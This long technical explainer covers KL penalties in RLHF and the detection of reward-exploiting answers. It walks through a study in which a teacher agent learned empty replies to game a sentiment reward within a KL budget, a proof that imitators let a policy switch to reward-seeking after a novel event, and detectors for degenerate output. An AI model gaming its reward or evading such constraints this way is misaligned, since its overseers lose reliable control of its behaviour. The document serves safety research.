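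This makes the reward comparatively safe for test-time training, in which a model trains on the problems it has to solve but without their answers. When a model trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy on them rose and stayed up, and it also improved on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. In another test, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 100 passes on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A single answer from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the untrained model. Training therefore did more than make the model reliably give the answer it already gave most often. Jin and colleagues report that test-time training on programming problems also collapses, but more slowly.

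These favourable conditions are unusual in reward learning from human feedback, which typically uses thousands of varied prompts and trains long enough for small biases in the score to build up. Confidence tracks correctness in mathematics, but many of these prompts are open-ended, so correctness may not be well defined for them.

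## The teacher that learned to say nothing

The KL penalties in the confidence experiments were weak or absent, but a strict limit on KL divergence might not have prevented the collapse either. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) tested a hard KL budget for a whole conversation. Their agent used most of the budget to start a pattern of empty replies, and continuing the pattern then added almost no KL divergence. They also prove that even an ideal imitator has a similar weakness. The paper appeared in 2024, and a peer-reviewed version followed in July 2025.

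### A conversation with a budget

The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation with a student, which is the base version of Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral. Each time the student finishes a reply, a small classifier called DistilBERT rates the reply's sentiment, and the agent gets a reward between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). The conversation ends at 256 tokens, and the agent learns to maximise its total reward.

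Cohen and colleagues chose this reward because it plausibly correlates with good teaching in ordinary conversations, but nobody would want an agent to maximise it. Many learned rewards share this defect.

Mixtral also serves as the base model for measuring the agent's KL divergence. The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token and could not find a weight that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything.

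They therefore built the limit into the agent. At each token, a small network proposes changes to Mixtral's next-token probabilities and sets the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use. The program then mixes the proposal with Mixtral's own probabilities until the mixture's KL divergence from Mixtral equals that amount. If Mixtral gives a token a probability of 1%, using 2 nats can raise it to about 58%, and raising it to 100% takes 4.6 nats. Once the budget is used up, the agent can only sample from Mixtral's own probabilities.

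The total budget was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. Training lasted six million tokens, and the budget rose from zero to its final value over the first half of training.

### Paying once for silence

With 20 nats, the agent learned to give blank replies. The student soon did the same, and the conversation became a list of speaker labels. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies before the conversation reached 256 tokens.

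An empty reply contains no sentiment, so the classifier gives it the neutral score of 0.5, half of what a delighted student's reply would score. But an empty exchange is very short. If it takes 10 tokens and an ordinary exchange takes 60, a conversation has room for 25 empty exchanges, which score 12.5 points in total, or four ordinary ones, which score at most 4.

The student's settings may have helped. Mixtral generated the student's replies at a temperature of 0.05, which is close to greedy decoding and so prone to loops. The agent is also penalized only for its own tokens, so it incurs no penalty when the student says nothing.

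The KL penalty per reply falls quickly because each empty reply makes the next one more probable, as with repeated sentences. Cohen and colleagues report that the first few replies account for a large part of the total penalty. For illustration, suppose Mixtral gives the first four empty replies probabilities of 0.005, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8, and every later one 0.98. Always writing empty replies then adds about 9.7 nats over the first four and 0.4 nats in total over the next twenty.

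A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the line spacing or make silence certain. The agent still used nearly all of it to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

### What 10 nats can buy

As with the stock reply, the smallest KL divergence that makes a behaviour certain is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the behaviour's probability under the base model. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if Mixtral would show it in one conversation in 22,000. For a behaviour it would show in one in 485 million, 20 nats is enough.

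Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, and the limit is much looser than it appears.

This is a judgement about the data, not a measurement, and the figure of 22,000 applies only to an agent that is always silent. An agent that is silent in half of its conversations could stay within 10 nats even if Mixtral were silent in only about one in 1.9 billion. Since the 10-nat agent had only moderate success, the argument holds only if real teachers are silent far less often than once in 22,000 conversations. The figure is also weak evidence of how often empty turns occur in web text, which may include blank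 templates and badly copied transcripts.

Varying the length of the conversation gives better evidence that the agent uses its budget mainly at the start. Cohen and colleagues trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halved the average budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although a smaller budget per token might be expected to keep the agent's behaviour closer to Mixtral's. In the illustration above, another 25 empty replies would add only about 0.5 nats, so a longer conversation just leaves more room for them after the switch.

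They conclude that people who train language models should consider total KL divergence rather than the average per token. An average of 0.04 nats per token sounds negligible, but over 512 tokens it adds up to about 20 nats, enough to change a conversation completely. However, a low cap on the total may also prevent improvements, because a long answer can differ from the base model's in many small, harmless ways that add up to more than 20 nats.

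### How the conversations compared

Cohen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of pairs that each teacher won, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | 20 nats against Mixtral | 10 nats against Mixtral | 20 nats against 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) |
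| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

Training made the teacher worse and simpler, and the harm was greater with the larger budget. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model and a fallible judge, but it should be able to detect whether a teacher is saying anything.

The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the experiment as a whole. Their width implies about 300 pairs for each comparison, but these pairs come from very few trained agents. There were three runs with 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and the team discarded one of the four because its agent had earned much less reward than the others. That is defensible if the question is how a well-optimised agent behaves, but an agent that fails to find the silent strategy would also earn less reward, so the discarded run might have been one in which the problem didn't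 appear.

The reward also favours silence unusually strongly because it adds up scores over replies in a conversation of fixed length. Shorter replies allow more replies and so a higher total, just as extra steps raised the reward in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. If the reward averaged the scores instead, a silent teacher would earn 0.5, less than any teacher whose students were mildly pleased. The experiment is therefore good evidence that silence incurs only a small penalty for departing from Mixtral, but it provides little evidence about how often a more careful reward would favour silence.

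### Why a careful imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

A base model learns to imitate a demonstrator, meaning whoever produced the data, and its training keeps the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator small. A KL budget limits the divergence from the agent to the imitator. Keeping both divergences small does not limit the divergence from the agent to the demonstrator, which is what the designer cares about.

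Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks like an excellent copy. The divergence from an agent to the imitator is only 0.04 nats if the agent takes the action 5% of the time, and 4.6 nats if it always takes it. In both cases, the divergence from the agent to the demonstrator is infinite.

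Cohen and colleagues prove that even an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction can give such behaviour more than a negligible probability. Solomonoff induction is an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The imitator then updates the weights on what it observes and predicts with the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

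The proof considers an event that has never happened before and shows that the imitator cannot rule out a sudden change of behaviour when it does happen:

1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrator so far.
2. Write a second program that behaves in the same way until the event happens and then pursues the agent's reward. It is longer than the first by the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a constant. Call this number $n$.
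3. The two programs have made identical predictions about everything up to now. The data therefore can't favour either one, and the second keeps at least $2^{-n}$ times the weight of the first.
4. The same construction works for every program, so programs that start pursuing the reward have a combined weight of more than $2^{-n}$.

If $\pi^*$ is the reward-seeking policy and $\xi$ is the imitator, then for any sequence of actions $a$ after the event,

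$$\xi(a) > 2^{-n}\,\pi^*(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \xi) < n \text{ bits}$$

Once something new has happened, the penalty for switching to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward is less than the length of the shortest description of the switch, no matter how many more actions the agent takes. For example, if the switch takes 20 bits to describe, the penalty is at most 13.9 nats.

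New events are also easy to find. Reaching the millionth step, for example, is a new event that takes few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest new event still to come remains very simple, with a description length that grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can therefore imitate faithfully, which uses none of its budget, until the event occurs and then use all of it.

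Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make things worse. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Under this limit, only the actions that are optimal for the reward become more probable. With a limit of 0.1, an agent could take a disastrous action 10% of the time even if the base model gave it a probability of zero, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence would rule that action out.

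### How far the theory reaches

Solomonoff induction can't run on any computer, and Mixtral isn't explicitly Bayesian. Cohen and colleagues regard the theory as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should make us wary of increasingly careful real systems. They also say current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

Their experiment supports most of the argument. Mixtral gives some probability to behaviour that a real teacher would hardly ever show, and reinforcement learning can amplify this behaviour with only a small increase in KL divergence, especially when it is simple. But the theorem also assumes that policies with nearly the highest reward have short descriptions, and they say they did not verify this. Silence is simple in itself and happened to suit the sentiment reward. The experiment has no example of a policy that is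 simple because "maximise this reward" is a short instruction.

A real reward model can have billions of parameters, so it may take a very large number of bits to describe. The theorem's upper bound on the KL divergence would then be far too high to be useful. A KL budget might still work well against complicated exploits, such as the string with a log-likelihood of −40 nats in the worked example. The evidence for danger is strongest for simple behaviour, which includes most degenerate text.

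### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model. They describe ordinary KL penalties as the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". When the base model is an imperfect imitator, the rule becomes "don't do anything that you know I would never do", and an agent can exploit whatever the imitator is unsure about. They would instead use the rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

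The replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Its imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose one model assigns a teacher probability 0.7 of explaining, 0.3 of asking a question and 0 of staying silent, while another assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The minimums are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9. With the remaining probability of 0.1, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

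The parameter $\alpha$ sets which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, it keeps the first two. It drops the third because 0.07 is less than 0.1 × 0.97. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious.

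If the true demonstrator $\mu$ is among the models and has a starting weight of $w$, it stays in the plausible set forever with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A lower reference probability can only raise a KL divergence, so for every policy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

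An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, the agent can't do it. An ordinary base model doesn't provide this guarantee.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants four features, such as a Michelin star, with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 each, which gives about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. On one request after 1,000 steps, the leading model assigned a choice a probability of 0.22, but a less likely model assigned it 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11.

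They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big)$$

The sum is finite, so $\theta_t$ must shrink toward zero, though the imitator may never entirely stop asking. The bound is too large to be useful in practice. In the restaurant example, with equal starting weights, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

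Nobody knows how to build this imitator for language. It has to compare all plausible models of the demonstrator at every step, which is feasible for half a million restaurant tables but not for every program or every possible neural network. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. The designer must choose $\alpha$ without knowing the demonstrator's starting weight.

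A designer could train several language models and take the minimum of their probabilities. Cohen and colleagues say this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on similar data could all assign silence a high probability, and taking the minimum would then not rule it out. Similarly, in the image experiments, an ensemble of Glow models did not reliably identify house numbers as unfamiliar.

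Even a perfect version has drawbacks. The agent must sometimes ask for help instead of acting, so people have to be available. A strict limit on inhuman behaviour could also prevent an agent from doing useful things that no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept this and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

### A version that can run today

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a related method that works with existing models, although they don't present it as a follow-up. It takes $k$ models, of which the designer believes that at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which. The method draws an answer $y$ from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

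$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities given to } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities given to } y}$$

If the method rejects an answer, it draws another, and after $R$ rejections it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. For example, suppose one of three models gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the other two give it 0.0001. With $s = 2$, the method accepts that answer about once in every 1,000 times it is drawn.

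In a small test with image models, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. With four attempts per prompt, the method returned a picture for all 30 prompts, and none contained a hidden number. Choosing a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

The method depends on the models agreeing. Kalai and colleagues warn that two good language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, and that their overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The method would then almost always refuse to answer.

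This could also favour degenerate text. Suppose three models each write the same stock reply 1% of the time, and an attempt ends in any other accepted reply 0.1% of the time. The method would rarely answer, but about ten of every eleven answers would be the stock reply. Agreement between models protects against a behaviour that only one of them has, but language models tend to share stock phrases.

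### Replies and later work

No replication of the teacher experiment appears to have come out by October 2026. Readers discussed the argument in the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that imitation isn't obviously more limited than reward, because anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Extrapolating rewards may still reach further, since, as a third commenter pointed out, a person could sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if that person would never have taken some of the steps.

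The same thread compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier badly wrong. One commenter suggests that a conversation should look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. A summary of the silent conversation, such as "the teacher ignored the student", would look strange even though nearly every token was predictable. However, the commenter notes that nobody knows whether a strange summary would also get a low probability. A reply in another forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, similarly suggests that a KL penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to restrain longer plans.

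Work on safety training has found the same concentration of KL divergence in the early tokens. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes "shallow alignment", in which most of the KL divergence between a model trained to refuse harmful requests and its base model falls on the first few tokens. After an opening such as "I cannot", the base model would continue with a refusal anyway. This works when the opening leads to a safe answer, but the training has little effect on later tokens. A designer can check for this pattern by computing the KL divergence separately at each position, as *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) does. Its method keeps the divergence high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general prompts.

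Other researchers have had the same trouble with fixed penalties. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training a Qwen mathematics model from its best checkpoint, penalising its KL divergence from that checkpoint. A standard weight did not keep training both stable and improving, and a weight of 1 penalised useful and useless changes alike. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason that does not depend on flawed rewards. The policy can improve much only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the best answers has fallen exponentially.

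A controller can adjust the weight during training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes an early version that raises the weight when the KL divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. With the lecture's settings, the weight changes by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. That might be too slow if an agent suddenly learns a strategy like staying silent. The controller also limits an average over many answers, whereas the budget in the teacher experiment applies to each conversation.

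Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models use a KL penalty against a purely predictive base model. That is no longer true, at least for training on problems with checkable answers. Lambert lists several projects that dropped the penalty, including Magistral from Mistral and GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement. DeepSeek-R1 kept a version of it, and the report on Kimi K3 doesn't mention one. The silent teacher is not a reason to remove the penalty, because removing it takes away even the weak protection it gave.

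Another option is to make the reward model itself more cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to be pessimistic, then trained policies with and without a KL penalty. The penalty helped a great deal with the original reward model. With the pessimistic one, the policy did better without the penalty, even though its KL divergence from the base model became large. A large divergence is therefore not always harmful, and the teacher learned to say nothing even though its divergence was small.

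## Detecting unfamiliar answers when high likelihood proves little

A likelihood penalty uses a language model's probabilities to detect answers that the reward model can't judge, but it misses repetitive and generic answers because they have high probability. Researchers have built other detectors, some for generated text in general and others for reward models.

### Perplexity as a score for text

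The simplest score is perplexity, which researchers have long used to measure fluency. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests it and other automatic scores by deliberately damaging good text. A score fails a test if the damaged text scores at least as well as the original.

For the repetition test, they appended copies of a text's last four tokens to its end. They measured the perplexity of Wikipedia paragraphs of up to 256 tokens under GPT-2 large. They also used a perplexity based on RoBERTa, computed by hiding each token in turn and predicting it from the words on both sides. For translations and summaries, they used BARTScore, the average log-probability of one text given another under the model BART. The table gives some of the results. Lower perplexity and higher BARTScore are better.

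| Copies added | GPT-2 perplexity | RoBERTa score | BARTScore, translation | BARTScore, summary given article | Repeated four-token phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.81 | 2.635 | −2.168 | −1.376 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 15.48 | 2.241 | −1.889 | −1.486 | 16.5% |
| 20 | 10.70 | 2.019 | −1.721 | −1.224 | 28.7% |
| 30 | 8.08 | 1.867 | −1.652 | −1.091 | 37.8% |

The last column, a simple count for the Wikipedia paragraphs, detects the damage immediately. Both perplexity scores improve with every batch of copies, so the problem isn't limited to left-to-right models. The BARTScore for summaries gets worse with 10 copies, which passes the test, but fails with 20. One version of BARTScore hardly changes because it measures the probability of the reference summary given the candidate, so a predictable candidate has no advantage.

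The total log-likelihood ranks these texts in the opposite order, as it did for the repeated sentence earlier. For a 200-token paragraph, GPT-2's perplexities imply totals of roughly −616 nats for the original, −658 with 10 copies and −669 with 30.

He and colleagues found the same reversal when they submitted a whole news article as its own summary. The copy had an average log-probability of −0.368 per token, against −1.376 for the human summary. The total log-probability was higher for the human summary, at −83 against −166 for the copy. They don't recommend using the total as a general fix, because it favours summaries that are too short.

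Nonsense made of stock phrases can also have low perplexity. The team collected the most frequent four-token phrases in Wikipedia text and strung them together at random into 256-token passages, with text like "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". GPT-2's perplexity was 25.64 for real paragraphs, 18.16 for passages made from the hundred most frequent phrases and 4.46 for passages made from the top ten. The end of each phrase is easy to predict from its beginning, and this outweighs the unlikely transitions between phrases.

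The same method didn't work in translation or summarisation, perhaps because random phrases have little to do with the source text. A likelihood penalty also conditions on a prompt, which should help against irrelevant phrases, but less against a polite template that fits almost any prompt.

Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. The team fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and scored their output with untuned models. The smallest untuned GPT-2 gave a perplexity of 21.08 to text from its own fine-tuned version and 24.36 to text from the largest fine-tuned model. OPT, with 2.7 billion parameters, ranked them the other way, at 24.24 and 17.20. Low perplexity therefore partly reflects how closely the scoring model is related to the model that wrote the text. This bias is usually present in reward learning, because the reference model is usually the one the policy started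 from.

### Measuring distance between representations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC articles and then gave it documents from other sources. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than its summaries of new BBC articles. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model were less certain about unfamiliar documents.

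One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A model can be confident in a useless summary like this because it can produce a fixed phrase without understanding the article. Across the datasets, the perplexities of familiar and unfamiliar documents overlapped heavily.

Their alternative uses the vectors that the model computes internally. They average the final-layer vectors of all tokens in a text to get one vector $z$, and fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the vectors of the training texts. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new text lies from the mean, relative to how much the training texts vary in that direction:

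$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

They then subtract the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of web text:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

Suppose a single feature averages 2 in the training texts with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 in web text with a standard deviation of 2. A text with the value 2 has a distance of 0 from the training texts and 1 from web text, so its score is 0 − 1 = −1 and it counts as familiar. A text with the value 0 has distances of 4 and 0, so its score is 4. Up to constants, this score is a log-likelihood ratio like the one in the image experiments, but it compares Gaussians over vectors instead of models over raw data.

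The table gives the AUROC for separating BBC articles from others, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both scores use the summary the model wrote.

| Unfamiliar documents | Perplexity | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |

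In English-to-French translation, perplexity's detection scores ranged from 0.343 to 0.657 across nine test sets. The relative distance scored at least 0.786 on eight of them and 0.355 on the ninth, a set of legal texts. No method detected the legal texts, which share more of their words with the training data than any other test set does.

Perplexity was still a reasonable guide to summary quality on familiar documents. On unfamiliar ones, combining it with the distance score worked much better than using perplexity alone.

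These experiments test whether a document is unfamiliar, not whether a bad answer to a familiar question stands out. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor summaries, such as ones with repeated text, look very different from human-written summaries, which would explain why scoring the output worked better than scoring the input in summarisation. If so, a loop would probably be caught. Their background may help, because they fit the second Gaussian for outputs to text that the model wrote for web pages, including its failures. A loop would then lie closer to the background, so a smaller distance would be subtracted from its score and it would look more unfamiliar.

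A stock phrase is harder to detect. If "All images are copyrighted" occurred as a summary in the BBC training data, its vector would lie close to familiar ones, and a detector that used only the summary's vector could miss it. The CNN article's vector would still look unfamiliar. In reward learning, the prompt is often ordinary and only the answer is bad, so the prompt's vector would not help detect it.

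### The ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base

A likelihood ratio needs a second model to compare with, and fine-tuning supplies one for free. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) proposes to compare the fine-tuned model $p_f$ with the base model $p_0$ it came from:

$$\mathrm{LR}(y) = \log p_f(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

A high value means that fine-tuning made the text more probable, which suggests that the text resembles the fine-tuning data.

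The earlier example, a 20-token sentence repeated ten times, has a log-likelihood of −63.6 nats under the base model. If fine-tuning adds 0.5 nats per token to text like the training data and leaves copying unchanged, an ordinary 200-token answer gains 100 nats. The loop gains 10 nats on its first sentence and nothing on the nine copies, because both models give each copied token a probability of 0.98. The gain is 0.5 nats per token for the ordinary answer and 0.05 for the loop, so the loop looks unfamiliar.

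This depends on the two models copying equally readily. If the fine-tuned model gives copied tokens a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives them only 0.5, the 180 copied tokens add about 121 nats to the log ratio. The loop then scores 0.66 nats per token and looks more familiar than the ordinary answer. Fine-tuning on repetitive text can make a model copy more readily, as Li and colleagues found with Llama 2.

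The same reasoning shows that a model trained not to loop, such as one trained with DITTO, should serve as $p_f$, where it would make loops look extremely unfamiliar. If it were used as $p_0$ instead, loops would look like the most familiar text.

An empty reply should score low under the ratio. Its typical log-probability was −9.1 nats under LLaMA-7B and −12.9 under Guanaco, its conversation-trained version, so the ratio is −3.8. A template can score much higher. If fine-tuning on polite customer service raises the probability of a 20-token template from 0.00001 to 0.01, the ratio is 6.9 nats, or 0.35 per token, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary answer.

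Adding the ratio to the reward is less of a departure than it seems. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and a ratio bonus of the same weight, the terms in $\log p_0$ cancel:

$$r + \beta \log \frac{p_f}{p_0} - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{p_0} = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{p_f}$$

The result is a KL penalty with the fine-tuned model as its reference. The bonus adds nothing new for a designer who already uses such a reference, and the penalty is still small for any text to which the fine-tuned model assigns too high a likelihood.

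### Penalising tokens that the reward model's data does not support

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes BSPO, a detection method that, unlike the ones so far, was designed for reward models. It builds on the finding that reward models judge answers badly when the answers contain tokens that their training data doesn't support. In one of the paper's runs, the reward model agreed with a stronger model's preferences on 75.9% of pairs of supported answers and 58.1% of pairs of unsupported ones.

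To estimate support, the method keeps the part of the language model that predicts the next token, which designers normally discard when building a reward model. The network then outputs both a reward, trained on the preference data as usual, and a next-token distribution $b$, trained to predict the answers in that data. Predicting the answers has a weight of only 0.01 in training and hardly changed how well the network predicted preferences.

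The penalty acts through the value function, a network that estimates how much reward a partial answer will go on to earn. Reinforcement learning makes a token more probable if it leads to a higher value than expected. The method changes the target that the value function learns:

$$\text{target after } y_t = \begin{cases} \text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } b(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > 0.0001 \\ -15 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

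The floor of −15 is below any value an answer could really have, so the policy learns to avoid tokens that lead to it. Tokens above the threshold are all treated the same, whether their probability is 0.0002 or 0.9. This removes the main fault of a likelihood penalty, because the policy gains nothing by making its answer more probable once every token has cleared the threshold.

The main experiments replaced human judges with an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3. Its labels were used to train three smaller reward models, which were then used to train Alpaca-7B. Under most of the competing methods, the large model's score eventually fell while the small model's score kept rising. With BSPO, both kept rising. BSPO also remained stable at KL divergences from the starting model where runs with only a KL penalty had already gone wrong.

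A second experiment used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won against the starting model. The ensemble takes the lowest score from several reward models.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The comparison would be more informative with a KL penalty, which only the first set of experiments included. Thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked well, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed the improvement. The 0.001 threshold probably excluded too many legitimate tokens, because good writing sometimes contains surprising names or words.

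The experiments tracked rewards, win rates, answer length and the number of unsupported tokens, but did not separately test for repetitive or stock answers. Average length stayed moderate with the penalty and approached the limit without it. This makes it unlikely that most answers in the penalized runs were endless loops or empty replies, but average length is weak evidence about milder repetition.

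Most degenerate text would pass by construction, though. Only the start of a loop contains uncertain tokens, and every later copy has a probability far above the threshold. A template is predictable throughout. The empty reply is a borderline case because it is a single token. If $b$ gave that token LLaMA-7B's typical probability of 1 in 9,100, the reply would narrowly pass a threshold of 1 in 10,000. At Alpaca's 1 in 56,000, it would fail that threshold but pass the equally successful threshold of 1 in 100,000.

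Passing the test doesn't raise such an answer's reward, because the method adds no bonus for probability. The reward model's scores determine which of the supported answers the policy favors. The paper proves that the method converges to the best supported policy, which is the right goal if the reward model scores all supported answers correctly. In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly gave a stock reply 2 points and good replies 1, so the best supported policy writes the stock reply every time. The published algorithm keeps an optional KL penalty, but in that example a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 gave almost the same result.

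The threshold also applies to each token separately, so it doesn't restrict the whole text much. An exploiting string with a log-likelihood of −40 nats could consist of five tokens at −8 nats each, all above the threshold of −9.2 nats. The paper mentions another gap, that the reward model's data might contain nothing relevant to an unfamiliar prompt.

### Distance in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, detect unfamiliar answers using the reward model's internal representation of them. Their reward model, InfoRM, turns an answer into a short vector and computes the reward from that vector alone. Training minimizes the information in the vector while keeping what is needed to predict which answer people preferred. This is meant to discard features, such as length, that happen to correlate with preference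 in the training data.

The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the vector and draws the entry from that Gaussian. The training loss includes a weighted penalty for the Gaussian's KL divergence from a standard Gaussian. An entry with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 carries no information and adds no penalty. An entry with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds about 2.3 nats times the weight, so it lowers the total loss only if it improves the prediction of preferences by more than that.

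Miao and colleagues then fit a Gaussian to the vectors of answers from the supervised model, the policy's starting point. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from this Gaussian in Mahalanobis distance, while normal answers lay close to it. The pattern was much less clear in an ordinary reward model's internal vectors. Simpler measures, such as Euclidean distance, didn't separate the two groups.

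The penalty subtracts this distance, times a weight, from the reward. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't restrict the wording as long as the vector stays close to those of familiar answers. The table compares it with a KL penalty, using the InfoRM reward model in both cases and GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the distance penalty won, tied and lost.

| Model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
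|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 33.4 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 |

The advantage is large on helpfulness and small on harmlessness, where exploitation was more common and some penalty was clearly needed. On Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM with no penalty lost 37.8% of harmlessness comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and won 29.7%.

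This is the best available evidence that a detector can catch degenerate answers. GPT-4's instructions for spotting exploitation listed excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and verbose or repetitive text. Overcautious answers are often stock refusals, so the outliers probably include both repetitive loops and template answers. But the published comparison doesn't separate the types of outlier, so a detector that caught every refusal and missed half the loops could look equally good. GPT-4 also supplied the labels and the win rates.

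The method has a blind spot for replies that the supervised model already writes fairly often. If a fixed reply makes up a share $q$ of the answers used to fit the Gaussian, it widens the Gaussian in its own direction, and its squared distance can never exceed

$$\frac{1-q}{q}$$

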